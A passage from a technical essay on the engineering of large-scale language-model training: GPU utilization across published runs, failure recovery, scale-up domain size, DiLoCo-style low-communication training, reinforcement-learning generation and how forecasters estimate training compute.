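Beam also needed to split sequences to limit its batch size. The figures for its warm-up phase imply batches of 50 million tokens, or 3,072 sequences of 16,384 tokens, which is one sequence for every two GPUs. If each GPU had processed whole sequences, the minimum batch would have been 101 million tokens. Reflection kept its attention and expert splits inside the NVLink domain, although two GPUs in an eight-GPU server could also have shared each sequence.

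Evidence from clusters of around 100,000 GPUs is scarcer. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the software Meta built for Llama 4. Meta's network spans several buildings, and a message between buildings takes 30 times as long as one within a rack. The software shortened training steps by up to 12% compared with NVIDIA's standard library, and made startup up to 11 times as fast on 96,000 GPUs. These gains are relative, so they don't show what fraction of its GPUs' peak speed Meta used.

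Meta also developed a way to overlap tensor-parallel transfers with arithmetic, including across two servers. In a test within one server, it made a sample workload 1.57 times as fast. If it works as well between servers, tensor parallelism outside a scale-up domain would slow training less than the earlier estimates suggest, because they assumed no overlap.

### Changing the software on the same hardware

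SK Telecom nearly tripled the speed of A.X K1's training by changing how it divided the model across GPUs. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* gives measurements from 512 H200s, all taken with the same batch size. The first layout used 8 pipeline stages and 32-way expert parallelism, which spread each set of experts over at least four servers. With this layout, each GPU achieved 95 trillion FLOP/s, about 10% of its 16-bit peak.

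SK Telecom then switched to 8-way expert parallelism, which fits in one server, and 16 pipeline stages. This raised the speed to 261 trillion FLOP/s. Using 8-bit arithmetic added 11%, and combining several operations in the loss calculation added 4%, for a final speed of 302 trillion FLOP/s, or 30% of the 16-bit peak. The company attributes the poor performance of wide expert parallelism mainly to the network in its cloud environment and warns that other clusters may behave differently. Because the company also changed the pipeline, the test doesn't isolate how much sending expert traffic between servers slowed training.

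Even the improved speed was below the 384 trillion FLOP/s that SK Telecom had assumed based on DeepSeek's results, so the company expanded the cluster during the run. Training on about 10 trillion tokens took 73 days, which works out to roughly 200 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, or 20% of peak. That average is a third lower than the benchmark. It covers the whole training period, including any interruptions and the long-sequence phase.

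Software written for eight-GPU servers can also perform badly on larger domains. Sul and colleagues timed mixture-of-experts layers from four open models on GB300 NVL72 racks. In nearly half of the configurations, a simple baseline built from PyTorch and NVIDIA's standard communication library was faster than every specialized system they compared it with. They identify three reasons:

- **Direction of transfers.** Older systems usually have each GPU push tokens to the others, which then wait for a signal from every sender. This signalling took 8 to 18% of the transfer time. Over NVLink, a GPU can fetch the tokens itself just as efficiently and needs almost no signalling.
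- **Size of transfers.** GPUs overlap communication with arithmetic by working on one chunk of tokens while receiving the next. The best chunk size ranged from 512 to 32,768 tokens, but many systems are designed around a single size.
- **Slower CPUs.** The CPUs in these racks took 1.5 to 3 times as long to start common operations as those in a conventional server, so GPUs lost more time whenever they had to wait for a CPU.

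Their own system, Mixture-of-Kittens, addresses all three. On 512 GPUs at Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, it raised training throughput from 761 to 1,070 tokens per second per GPU, a factor of 1.41. The team changed only the software for the expert layers. Several of the researchers work at Cursor, but they published the code and the settings they used for the competing systems in the layer tests.

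The gains were largest when each GPU had few tokens, as happens when a developer divides a fixed batch among more GPUs. In one test, 64 GPUs ran the forward pass of a layer with the dimensions of Kimi K2.7. The fastest existing software took 2.6 milliseconds whether each GPU had 2,048 tokens or 1,024, so halving the work saved no time. Mixture-of-Kittens took 1.3 milliseconds with 2,048 tokens and 1.0 with 1,024, so adding GPUs would still bring diminishing returns even with the better software.

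### Comparing the figures

Small runs provide a baseline because their GPUs have little to communicate. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes five Romanian language models, with 160 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on four H100s. Utilization averaged 45% across the five models and peaked at about 50% for the mid-sized ones. Llama 3.1 405B's utilization on 16,384 GPUs was only a little below this baseline.

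The table shows utilization as a share of 16-bit peak speed. The figures for DeepSeek-V3, the full A.X K1 run and the full Beam run are estimates based on the 6-FLOP rule.

| Run | Accelerators | Utilization | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurograf, five models | 4 H100 | 45% | All training |
| Llama 2 7B, fixed batch | 16 H100 | 40% | Short test |
| Llama 2 7B, fixed batch | 256 H100 | Under 15% | Short test |
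| Llama 3.1 405B | 8,192 H100 | 43% | Normal training |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 H100 | 41% | Normal training |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800 | 35% | Reported GPU-hours |
| A.X K1 | 512 H200 | 30% | Short test |
| A.X K1 | 1,024, then 1,536 H200 | About 20% | Whole run |
| Beam | 6,144 GB300 | 21% | Steady training |
| Beam | 6,144 GB300 | 13% | Whole run |

Developers calculate utilization in different ways, so small differences between runs mean little. One difference is which number format's peak speed they divide by. DeepSeek trained mostly in 8-bit arithmetic, but its 35% is a share of the 16-bit peak and would be only 17% of the 8-bit peak. Tao and colleagues also divide by the 16-bit peak for their 8-bit runs, and they warn readers not to interpret the result as a share of 8-bit speed.

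Developers also differ in whether they count attention operations. Reflection leaves them out, which makes little difference for Beam's main training phase, where attention took about 2% of the operations. Utilization by this measure fell to 13.7% with 32,000-token sequences and 7.7% with 512,000-token sequences. Attention takes a larger share of the work in longer sequences, so this measure probably understates how busy the GPUs were.

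Test conditions can make results look better than they would be in real training. Tao and colleagues assigned tokens to experts at random in their main speed tests, which avoids the shifting, uneven loads that a trained router produces. Their servers have eight-GPU domains, and they caution against comparing their results directly with NVIDIA's from 72-GPU racks, because the models, batches and software also differ.

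Frontier labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic rarely publish their utilization, and most of the open models in the table were trained on a few thousand GPUs or fewer. Frontier labs may get higher utilization because they have more engineers to tune their software, or lower utilization because their clusters are much larger.

### Failures

Normally, every GPU has to work for training to continue. When one fails, the whole cluster stops until the faulty server is replaced, then restarts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and optimizer. Larger clusters fail more often and take longer to restart.

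*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) reports that a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs spent 95 to 97% of its time on productive training. At 100,000 GPUs, the paper puts the time between failures at 18 minutes and the restart time at 10 minutes. That would leave only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44%, for productive training.

That estimate assumes a much higher failure rate than Meta saw on the smaller cluster. The 32,000-GPU job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. With eight GPUs per server, the same rate on 100,000 GPUs would mean an interruption every 50 minutes, and training would be productive 80% of the time. But the higher rate isn't implausible, because Reflection had to restart Beam's training 103 times in about 20 days, equivalent to a failure every 17 minutes on 100,000 GPUs.

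Beam's restarts also slowed training after the downtime ended. Training typically resumed after 9.7 minutes, but the cluster then needed another 34 minutes to reach 90% of its normal speed. Reflection raised goodput from 73% to 92% for the last fifth of the run by improving fault detection, changing how often it saved checkpoints and making other fixes. Part of the original loss was therefore avoidable on the same hardware.

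Meta's solution lets most of the cluster continue while one part restarts. It divides the GPUs into 10 to 20 groups, each with a complete copy of the model. If a GPU fails, only its group restarts. The group then downloads the current weights from the others and contributes a gradient of zero to the step in progress, after which all the copies match again. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the delay per failure from 10 minutes to 3, which Salpekar and colleagues estimate would raise productive time from 44% to 80%. The batch shrinks while a group is missing. The researchers found that this had no significant effect on model quality, but they inferred it from experiments on 256 GPUs.

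### Larger domains and spare GPUs

Larger scale-up domains make each failure more costly, because one dead GPU can idle its whole tensor-parallel group. If a fraction f of GPUs have failed at random, the share of groups of size T with at least one failure is:

**Share affected = 1 − (1 − f)^T**

With 0.1% of GPUs out of service, the loss of capacity is 0.8% for groups of 8 and 6.2% for groups of 64. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at NVIDIA and Carnegie Mellon University, reports the same 6% loss for groups of 64 in a 32,000-GPU cluster, though elsewhere it describes the loss as nearly 10%. The researchers also simulated 15 days of failures at the rate Meta reported for Llama 3, assuming hardware repairs take three to five days. In that simulation, more than 0.1% of the GPUs were out of service 81% of the time.

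One proposal is to let a group continue with fewer GPUs after some fail. In the main simulation, each group has 32 GPUs. If two fail, the other 30 split the layers, and that copy of the model processes 7 sequences per step instead of 8. Alternatively, the rack can give the remaining GPUs 15% more power so that they still process all 8, provided it can supply that power and remove the extra heat.

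The table compares these options with dropping every copy of the model that contains a failed GPU. The second column gives the largest loss when up to 0.4% of GPUs have failed. The third gives the spare capacity needed to train without pauses at the full batch size.

| Response to a failed GPU | Throughput lost | Spare GPUs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the whole copy of the model | 12% | 2,880 (9% of the cluster) |
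| Continue with a smaller group | 3% | 512 (1.6%) |
| Continue with a smaller group and more power | Under 1% | None |

These results come from a simulator that the researchers checked against real runs on up to 512 GPUs. They tested the uneven split itself on only two eight-GPU servers, where it slowed training by less than 1%.

The same study suggests that larger domains are worthwhile despite the failures. It compares domain sizes for a 480-billion-parameter model with a fixed batch of 16 million tokens. Domain size made little difference on 8,000 GPUs, but on 32,000, throughput per GPU was 87% of the reference level with 32-GPU domains and 68% with 8-GPU domains. Throughput was therefore 28% higher with the larger domains.

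The minimum batch size helps explain this result. With 8,192-token sequences, 32,000 GPUs need about 34 million tokens per step in domains of 8, twice the batch in the simulation, but only about 8 million in domains of 32. The 28% gain is also larger than the 12% that the cluster could lose by dropping damaged copies.

Reflection kept spare GPUs in every rack to handle failures during Beam's training. It trained on 64 of each rack's 72 GPUs and gave the other eight lower-priority work until it needed them as replacements. The 96 racks that supplied Beam's 6,144 GPUs would have contained 6,912 GPUs.

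## Training that synchronizes less often

In the runs described so far, every copy of the model gets the same update after each step, so all the accelerators must exchange gradients before any can continue. Developers can also divide accelerators into groups that communicate with each other much less often. One method lets each group take many steps alone before the groups merge their weights. Another has separate groups generate answers for reinforcement learning.

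### Exchanging gradients between sites

Distance alone doesn't force a developer to synchronize less often. Suppose two sites train Llama 3.1 405B together. Each site first sums its own gradients, so only one set of 405 billion numbers has to travel in each direction per step. At 4 bytes per number, that is 1.6 TB. Sending it in one second requires a bandwidth of about 13 terabits per second (Tbit/s) in each direction. Sending 2-byte numbers over the four seconds of the backward pass would require only 1.6 Tbit/s.

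Delay matters little, because this exchange happens once per step. A signal crosses 4,000 kilometres of optical fibre in about 20 milliseconds, while a step takes 6 seconds. Tensor parallelism would be far too slow over that distance, because it exchanges data in every layer.

Companies already build links with enough bandwidth. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) advertises a system that joins data centers over 83 kilometres of fibre at 136 Tbit/s, with a round-trip time of 0.9 milliseconds. Meta's links between regions carry more than a thousand times the 13 Tbit/s in the example.

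Larger clusters need more bandwidth because their models are larger and their steps can be shorter. A cluster of 500,000 B200s in 72-GPU racks might train a model nine times the size of Llama, with 15 TB of gradients and steps of about 2.4 seconds. Keeping the gradient exchange to a sixth of each step, as in the 13 Tbit/s example, would require about 290 Tbit/s. Adding sites also increases traffic, because in an all-reduce each site sends one copy of the gradients with two sites and 1.75 copies with eight.

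### What developers have disclosed

Google trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, across several data centers. The Gemini Ultra technical report describes synchronous training that split the model within each TPU pod and the batch across pods. Google also trained Gemini 2.5 across several data centers, using pods of 8,960 TPU v5p chips. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had pre-trained GPT-4.5 in several data centers at once.

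In November 2025, Microsoft announced a dedicated fibre network to join its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta. Lee, Bayani and colleagues (2026) credit Prometheus, a Meta cluster that spans several buildings, with making the company's Muse models possible (*Inside Prometheus*). Shilov (2026) reports that power and cooling limits are pushing clusters beyond single data centers, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to connect them across regions (*Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*).

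A fast link between two sites doesn't prove that one training run used both. The developer might use the second site for experiments, serving customers or generating reinforcement learning data.

### How DiLoCo works

DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, reduces how often groups of accelerators have to communicate. With M groups that merge every H steps, it works as follows:

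1. Every group starts with the same weights, θ.
2. Each group trains on its own share of the data for H steps with an ordinary optimizer, usually AdamW, and ends with weights θ_m.
3. Each group calculates how far its weights have moved: **Δ_m = θ − θ_m**.
4. The groups average these changes: **Δ = (Δ_1 + … + Δ_M) / M**.
5. An outer optimizer treats Δ as if it were a gradient and uses it to update θ. Every group copies the new weights and starts again.

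If the outer optimizer simply subtracted Δ, the new weights would be the average of the groups' weights. DiLoCo instead uses momentum, which adds part of the previous updates to each new one, so changes that recur from one merge to the next build up. Momentum produces much better models than plain averaging.

With H = 100, two sites training Llama 3.1 405B would exchange 1.6 TB every ten minutes instead of every six seconds, an average of about 22 gigabits per second (Gbit/s). But in the basic version the GPUs wait during each exchange, so they need a link faster than this average. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated this for the same model with 26-second steps. For the GPUs to spend 95% of their time computing, ordinary data parallelism needed 324 Gbit/s. DiLoCo with H = 100 needed 34 Gbit/s,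 still about a tenth as much, even though it communicated only a hundredth as often.

### What infrequent merging costs

Charles and colleagues also measured how DiLoCo affects the trained model. They trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, tuning the settings for each and merging every 30 steps. They then used the results to choose settings for models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters. The table shows the change in loss relative to data parallelism, with a dash for the combination they didn't test.

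| Parameters | 1 group | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |

Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so offsetting even these small increases in loss takes a much larger percentage increase in compute. By the study's fit for data-parallel training, making up for a 0.3% higher loss takes about 6% more compute, and making up for a 1.1% higher loss takes about 25% more. Splitting a 2.4-billion-parameter run into eight groups therefore wasted about a fifth of its compute.

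The comparison also makes DiLoCo look somewhat better than it is. DiLoCo with a single group saves no communication, but it still did better than ordinary data parallelism because of its outer momentum, which a tightly connected cluster could use too. For the 2.4-billion-parameter model, the loss was 1.5% higher with eight groups than with one. At 10 billion parameters, two groups matched the loss of one, and four groups had a loss 0.5% higher.

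The penalty shrank steadily with model size up to 2.4 billion parameters. For four groups it was no smaller at 10 billion, though better-tuned settings might have reduced it.

Using many more groups raises the loss much more, at least for small models. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) reports that a 178-million-parameter model's loss was 16.5% higher with 128 groups than with data parallelism. The paper's merging method reduced the gap to about 10%.

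Merging less often can also worsen a model's predictions. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), increasing H, the number of training steps between merges, from 100 to 1,000 raised DiLoCo's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 18.7 to 28.2 after 10 billion tokens. Charles and colleagues found that larger models tolerate infrequent merging better.

*DistP* (Jovanović, Iacob and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation for why adding groups hurts training. With a fixed amount of text, doubling the number of groups halves the number of steps each group takes, but leaves each group's gradients as noisy as before. Doubling each group's batch instead also halves the number of steps, but makes the gradients less noisy. Raising the learning rate by a factor of √2 then compensates for both changes. No single adjustment does the same when groups are added.

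Poorly chosen settings can hurt a model more than splitting its training does. Jovanović and colleagues tuned the settings on a 29-million-parameter model and scaled them up for an 823-million-parameter one, which reached a loss 8.1% lower than it did with the learning-rate formula from Charles and colleagues. A frontier developer can't afford many full-sized test runs, so it would have to trust rules like these for models far larger than the ones researchers tested.

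### Larger batches, but the same floor

DiLoCo tolerates larger total batches than data parallelism does. In fits by Charles and colleagues, the best batch size for a 2.4-billion-parameter model was 2.4 times as large with two groups as with data parallelism, and 3.5 times as large with eight. It was 1.7 times as large even with one group, so the outer momentum explains part of the gain. The batch-size tests stopped at 2.4 billion parameters and 48 billion tokens, far short of a frontier run.

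DiLoCo doesn't lower the minimum total batch size, because every accelerator still has to process tokens at every local step. In Nesov's example, 1.2 million H100s in eight-GPU servers would process 1.2 billion tokens at a time, or 150 million per group if they were split into eight groups.

A higher tolerance for large batches could make that floor less wasteful. By Bergsma's formula, such a run would need more than four and a half times the minimum data. If eight groups also raised the critical batch size 3.5-fold, the run would need about twice the minimum. This second estimate is speculative because it applies a result about the best batch size for small models to the critical batch size of a much larger run.

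### Streaming and decoupled versions

Streaming DiLoCo (2025) divides the weights into fragments and merges them at different steps, so the link carries a steady flow of traffic instead of occasional bursts. The groups keep training while a fragment is in transit.

But all the groups still have to advance together, so one slow or broken group delays the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by letting groups train without waiting for one another. A central program running on ordinary CPUs collects each fragment from whichever groups are ready, gives more weight to groups that have processed more text, and sends back the merged result.

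In the Decoupled DiLoCo experiments, the groups merge one of 24 fragments at each step, and each merge can take up to two steps. In simulations of a 5-billion-parameter model spread over eight data centers, with one-second steps, data parallelism needed 198 Gbit/s to keep chips computing 95% of the time. Decoupled DiLoCo needed 3.3 Gbit/s, or 0.84 Gbit/s if the groups sent their changes as 4-bit numbers. With the same merge schedule, 4-bit numbers and six-second steps, Llama 3.1 405B would need an average of about 11 Gbit/s between two sites.

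The resulting models were about as good as those from data parallelism. With eight groups, a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks and 58.8 on vision benchmarks, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for data parallelism. A 9-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher on text than its data-parallel version and 0.9 points lower on vision. Small mixture-of-experts models also came close to their data-parallel versions. Going from eight groups to sixteen left a 2-billion-parameter model's text score unchanged but cut its vision score from 37.6 to 33.6.

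Google DeepMind also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that this was more than 20 times as fast as conventional synchronization. The paper calls the comparison somewhat contrived, because a developer planning a large synchronous run would reserve extra bandwidth between the regions, and the team hadn't.

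Failures disrupt training less when groups of chips work independently. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, so one fails every 26 seconds. With eight independent groups, the cluster did useful work 88% of the time. With data parallelism, it did useful work 58% of the time if training could continue with fewer chips, and 27% if it had to stop. The simulation assumed a failure rate per chip more than three times the one behind Meta's estimate for 100,000 GPUs.

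Merging without waiting for every group can harm the model if the groups run at different speeds. In a test that mixed two generations of TPU, merging as soon as any group was ready gave a vision score of 25.7, compared with 37.6 when every group waited for the slowest. A short grace period for other groups to report raised the score to 37.0 without leaving any chips idle.

The direct comparisons with data parallelism described here only cover models of up to 10 billion parameters. Developers have used related methods to train larger models. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin et al., 2026) describes one with 72 billion parameters that was trained over the internet, but even that model is less than a fifth of the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

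### Generating answers for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a checker scores the answers, and training makes the better answers more likely. Generating answers requires only the forward pass, and different groups of GPUs can work on different problems without exchanging data with each other. Each group only needs to receive new weights occasionally and send back text.

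The weights of a 535-billion-parameter model take up about 1.07 TB at 2 bytes each, so sending a new copy to a site every ten minutes requires 14 Gbit/s. The answers are much smaller, since 100 million tokens at 8 bytes each take up less than a gigabyte.

Prime Intellect, a company that develops decentralized training, used this approach to train INTELLECT-2 (2025), a 32-billion-parameter model. GPUs around the world generated the answers. Each new set of weights was about 62 GB and took an average of 14 minutes to send to them. Generating the answers used about 4.5 times as much compute as training on them.

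That ratio depends on how the developer trains. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter and training on it takes 6, so generation would be only a quarter of the arithmetic if the developer trained on every token once. But developers often discard answers, for example when the model gets a problem right every time and has nothing to learn from it. GPUs also generate text inefficiently. If generation ran at 5% utilization and training at 40%, generation would take 73% of the GPU time even without discarded answers.

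The share of total training compute that goes to reinforcement learning varies widely. DeepSeek reported using about 147,000 GPU-hours to turn DeepSeek-V3 into its reasoning model R1, or 5 to 6% of the GPU-hours used for pre-training. In late 2025, it reported that post-training for DeepSeek-V3.2 cost more than 10% as much as pre-training. xAI said in July 2025 that it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale." If other frontier developers have done the same, a large part of their training compute could come from groups of GPUs with slow connections between the groups.

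### Why domain size still matters for generation

Each group must still hold the whole model and run it quickly, which favours large scale-up domains. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. Training it takes 16 bytes per parameter for weights, gradients and optimizer data. The total is 8.6 TB, which would fill the memory of almost six eight-GPU B200 servers. Wojdyla's team trained the model on 72-GPU racks at 21.5% utilization.

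Generation needs only the weights and a cache of keys and values for each answer in progress. The table shows how much memory is left for these caches if each weight takes 2 bytes and each domain stores one copy of the model.

| Domain | Memory (TB) | Weights (TB) | Left for answers (TB) | Left per GPU (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 0.64 | 1.07 | Model doesn't fit | – |
| 8 GPUs from a GB200 rack | 1.49 | 1.07 | 0.42 | 52 |
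| 72 GPUs in a GB200 rack | 13.4 | 1.07 | 12.3 | 171 |

Using the whole rack as one domain leaves more than three times as much free memory per GPU as dividing it into groups of eight, because all the GPUs share a single copy of the weights. They can then work on more answers at once, which raises utilization. Storing each weight in 1 byte would let this model fit on one server with eight H100s, but Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would still need 2.8 TB, more than four of those servers can hold.

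A larger domain also finishes each answer sooner. A model generates one token at a time, and with many answers in progress the GPUs must read nearly all the weights from memory for every token. Eight GPUs with 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth each take about 17 milliseconds to read 1.07 TB, and 72 take about 1.9 milliseconds. Sending tokens to experts and back adds roughly 1.2 milliseconds in a model with 60 layers, if each exchange takes 10 microseconds. An answer of 100,000 tokens would therefore take about 30 minutes on eight GPUs and 5 minutes on 72.

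These are best cases, since they leave out reading the cache. A pipeline across several servers would also provide enough memory, but each token would pass through the servers in turn, so it wouldn't finish any sooner. If the experts were split across servers, the servers could read the weights in parallel, but every exchange would use the slower network.

### Stale answers

If the GPUs that train the model wait for every answer, a few very long ones can leave most of the cluster idle. Asynchronous systems avoid this by letting generation continue while the trainer updates the weights, so some answers come from an older version of the model.

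To correct for training on answers from an older version of the model, the trainer can weight each token's update by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the older one. The correction works less well as the two versions differ more. Most algorithms limit extreme ratios to keep training stable, so some tokens in old answers contribute little.

Prime Intellect found no loss of performance when training on answers up to four updates old. *AReaL* (2025) reports training up to 2.77 times as fast as with synchronous systems. Its models did well when trained on answers a few updates old, but worse when there was no limit on age. Slow generation makes it harder to keep answers recent. If the trainer updates the weights every five minutes, an answer that takes 30 minutes on eight GPUs is six updates old when it finishes, while one that takes five minutes on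 a full rack is only one update old.

Staleness also limits how many GPUs can usefully generate answers. More GPUs produce more answers between updates. The trainer can use all the answers in a larger batch, which eventually brings diminishing returns, or spread them over more updates, which makes them older when they are used. Reinforcement learning therefore has a similar batch size problem, even though the GPUs generating answers hardly communicate.

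### Which constraints remain

| Method | What it makes unnecessary | What still limits the run |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism across sites | Having all the GPUs at one site | Terabits per second between sites, the batch floor, and waiting for failed or slow GPUs |
| DiLoCo | Exchanging gradients at every step | The batch floor, a higher loss with many groups, and waiting for slow groups |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | Waiting for failed or slow groups | The batch floor, and uncertainty about large models and more than eight groups |
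| Separate generation for reinforcement learning | Fast links between the groups that generate answers | Memory and speed within each domain, the age of answers, and how many the trainer can use |

DiLoCo also can't make one large cluster out of many tiny ones, because each group must train a complete copy of the model. At 16 bytes per parameter, Kimi K3 would take up 45 TB before counting activations, so each group would need about 70 H100 servers or four GB200 racks. The GPUs within a group must still exchange activations and gradients at every step, so their scale-up domains and scale-out network matter just as much as in an ordinary run.

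## From a GPU count to usable compute

A GPU count gives only peak compute. Estimating effective training compute also requires the utilization and the amount of data that an oversized batch wastes:

**Effective training compute = N · F · t · u / (1 + B / B_crit)**

N is the number of GPUs in the run, F is each GPU's peak speed in FLOP/s, t is the duration in seconds and u is the utilization. B is the batch size, and B_crit is McCandlish's critical batch size, at which a run needs twice the minimum data. A developer can't go below the batch floor without slowing the GPUs, so B is the larger of the developer's preferred batch size and the floor.

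Llama 3.1 405B provides a check on this calculation. Epoch AI gives its training time as 72 days on 16,000 H100s, which could perform 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP in that time at peak speed. At 40% utilization, they would deliver 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the 3.8 × 10^25 that the 6-FLOP rule gives. The batch was 16.8 million tokens and the fits give a B_crit of 120 to 141 million, so dividing by about 1.13 in the last step leaves 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The run therefore lost 60% of its peak compute to low utilization and about 12% of the remainder to the large batch.

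### Two clusters with equal peak compute

The batch matters much more for Nesov's two hypothetical clusters. One has 1.2 million H100s in domains of 8, and the other has 500,000 B200s in domains of 72. Both peak at about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilization, either could deliver 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, enough to train a dense model with 4.4 trillion parameters on 140 trillion tokens.

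With 8,192-token sequences, the batch-size floor is about 1.23 billion tokens for the H100s and 57 million for the B200s. The table shows how much data each cluster would need at its floor, as a multiple of the minimum. Zhang's fit gives the batch size that needs 20% more data than the minimum, so B_crit in the table is five times that batch size.

| Source of B_crit | Minimum data (trillion tokens) | B_crit (million tokens) | 1.2 million H100s | 500,000 B200s |
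|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang's fit | 15.6 | 141 | 9.7 | 1.4 |
| Bergsma's fit | 15.6 | 120 | 11 | 1.5 |
| Zhang's fit | 140 | 395 | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| Bergsma's fit | 140 | 330 | 4.7 | 1.2 |
| Ten times Zhang's fit | 140 | 3,950 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Constant, based on OLMo | Any | 85 | 15 | 1.7 |

Zhang's formula gives somewhat lower figures if both the data and the result are in tokens, as Bergsma and colleagues read it. The H100s would need 7.8 times the minimum data for the smaller run and 3.4 times for the larger, and the B200s would need 1.3 and 1.1 times. The last row assumes that the critical batch size stops growing at the 17 million tokens measured on OLMo models, and that a batch of that size needs 20% more data. The OLMo test used a different criterion, so this is only a rough pessimistic case.

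By Zhang's fit, the larger run would take 103 days on the B200s and a year on the H100s. If the H100 run stopped after 90 days, the cluster would have processed 140 trillion tokens, but the model would have learned only as much as it could from about 14 trillion in small batches. That is a tenth of the data, less than the quarter that the running times suggest, because the critical batch size is smaller early in training.

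All of these figures rest on a long extrapolation. A run on 140 trillion tokens would use more than 5,000 times as much data as the longest run behind Zhang's fit. The H100 cluster's batch would need only 20% more data if the true critical batch size were about 15 times as high as the fit predicts. That seems unlikely but possible, since DeepSeek and SK Telecom already train sparse models with larger batches than these fits would suggest.

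### Cheaper ways to use the H100s

The larger figures in the table are upper bounds because they assume that the developer puts every GPU on one run and gives each server its own sequence. A developer who faced a fourfold increase in data would look for a more efficient option. The next table compares some alternatives for the H100 cluster, using Zhang's fit and 140 trillion tokens. Speed is the rate at which the cluster processes text, and progress also accounts for the extra data. Both are relative to a cluster that runs at its normal utilization and wastes no data.

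| Layout | Batch (million tokens) | Speed | Data needed | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sequence per server | 1,229 | 100% | 4.1× | 24% |
| Half as many microbatches as pipeline stages | 614 | 67% | 2.6× | 26% |
| Tensor parallelism across two servers | 614 | 65% | 2.6× | 25% |
| 4,096-token sequences | 614 | 100% | 2.6× | 39% |
| Context parallelism across eight servers | 154 | 92% | 1.4× | 66% |
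| B200 racks, for comparison | 57 | 100% | 1.1× | 87% |

Two of these options reduce the batch size but also lower utilization, so they gain almost nothing. Shorter sequences help more and have little downside during the main phase of training, when many developers already use sequences of 4,096 tokens. They don't suit the later phases, when developers train the model to handle long documents.

Context parallelism helps most. The 92% comes from the earlier estimate for Llama 3.1 405B, which leaves out fixed delays and may be too optimistic for short sequences. If the estimate holds, the B200 cluster would train the model about 1.3 times as fast as the H100 cluster, instead of 3.6 times. The smaller ratio is the better guide because the actual loss from small domains is the loss under the workable option that loses the least compute.

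The developer could also use fewer GPUs. With one sequence per server, 300,000 H100s would train the model 58% as fast as all 1.2 million, because their minimum batch size is only 307 million tokens. The remaining 900,000 would accomplish more on three other training runs, on experiments or on serving customers, so a developer with this cluster would probably never use all of it for one run.

### How forecasters estimate training compute

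Developers rarely publish the numbers in the formula, so forecasters have to infer them. If forecasters know the number of chips and the training duration, they multiply these by the chips' peak speed and an assumed utilization. If they know the model's parameter count and the number of training tokens, they can use the 6-FLOP rule. For most closed models they have neither set of numbers, so they estimate compute from spending, electricity or prices.

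The link between spending and compute is simple. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOP into dollars with this formula:

**Cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP/s × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour**

They assume a utilization of 15 to 35% for pre-training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. Running the formula in reverse shows how uncertain spending-based estimates are. A developer who spends $100 million on H100-class GPUs at $2 per hour gets 50 million GPU-hours, or 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP at 25% utilization. Across both ranges, the same $100 million could buy between 1.8 and 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

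The utilization figure in these estimates already includes the effect of the network. Denain and Wu chose a lower range than their organization, Epoch AI, normally uses because the GPUs were H800s, which have the H100's peak speed but slower interconnect. A forecaster who takes utilization from real runs and then subtracts more for slow networks would count the same loss twice. The forecaster still has to subtract the batch penalty separately.

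Reinforcement learning makes utilization harder to estimate because much of the time goes to generating text. Denain and Wu put utilization in this stage at 5 to 20% in their main text and 1 to 10% in their appendix. If a developer divides GPU time equally between pre-training at 40% utilization and reinforcement learning at 10%, average utilization is 25%.

Epoch AI started its forecast of 2030 training runs with electricity. It estimated that an H100 needs 1,700 watts, including cooling and supporting equipment, so Llama 3.1 405B's cluster needed 27 megawatts. It then projected that AI data centers in the United States would have about 30 gigawatts by 2030. The best-supplied company might control 33% of that and devote 80% of its share to one run, which would then use 26% of the total, or about 8 gigawatts. Epoch AI gave an uncertainty range of 2 to 45 gigawatts.

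### How much of a fleet trains one model

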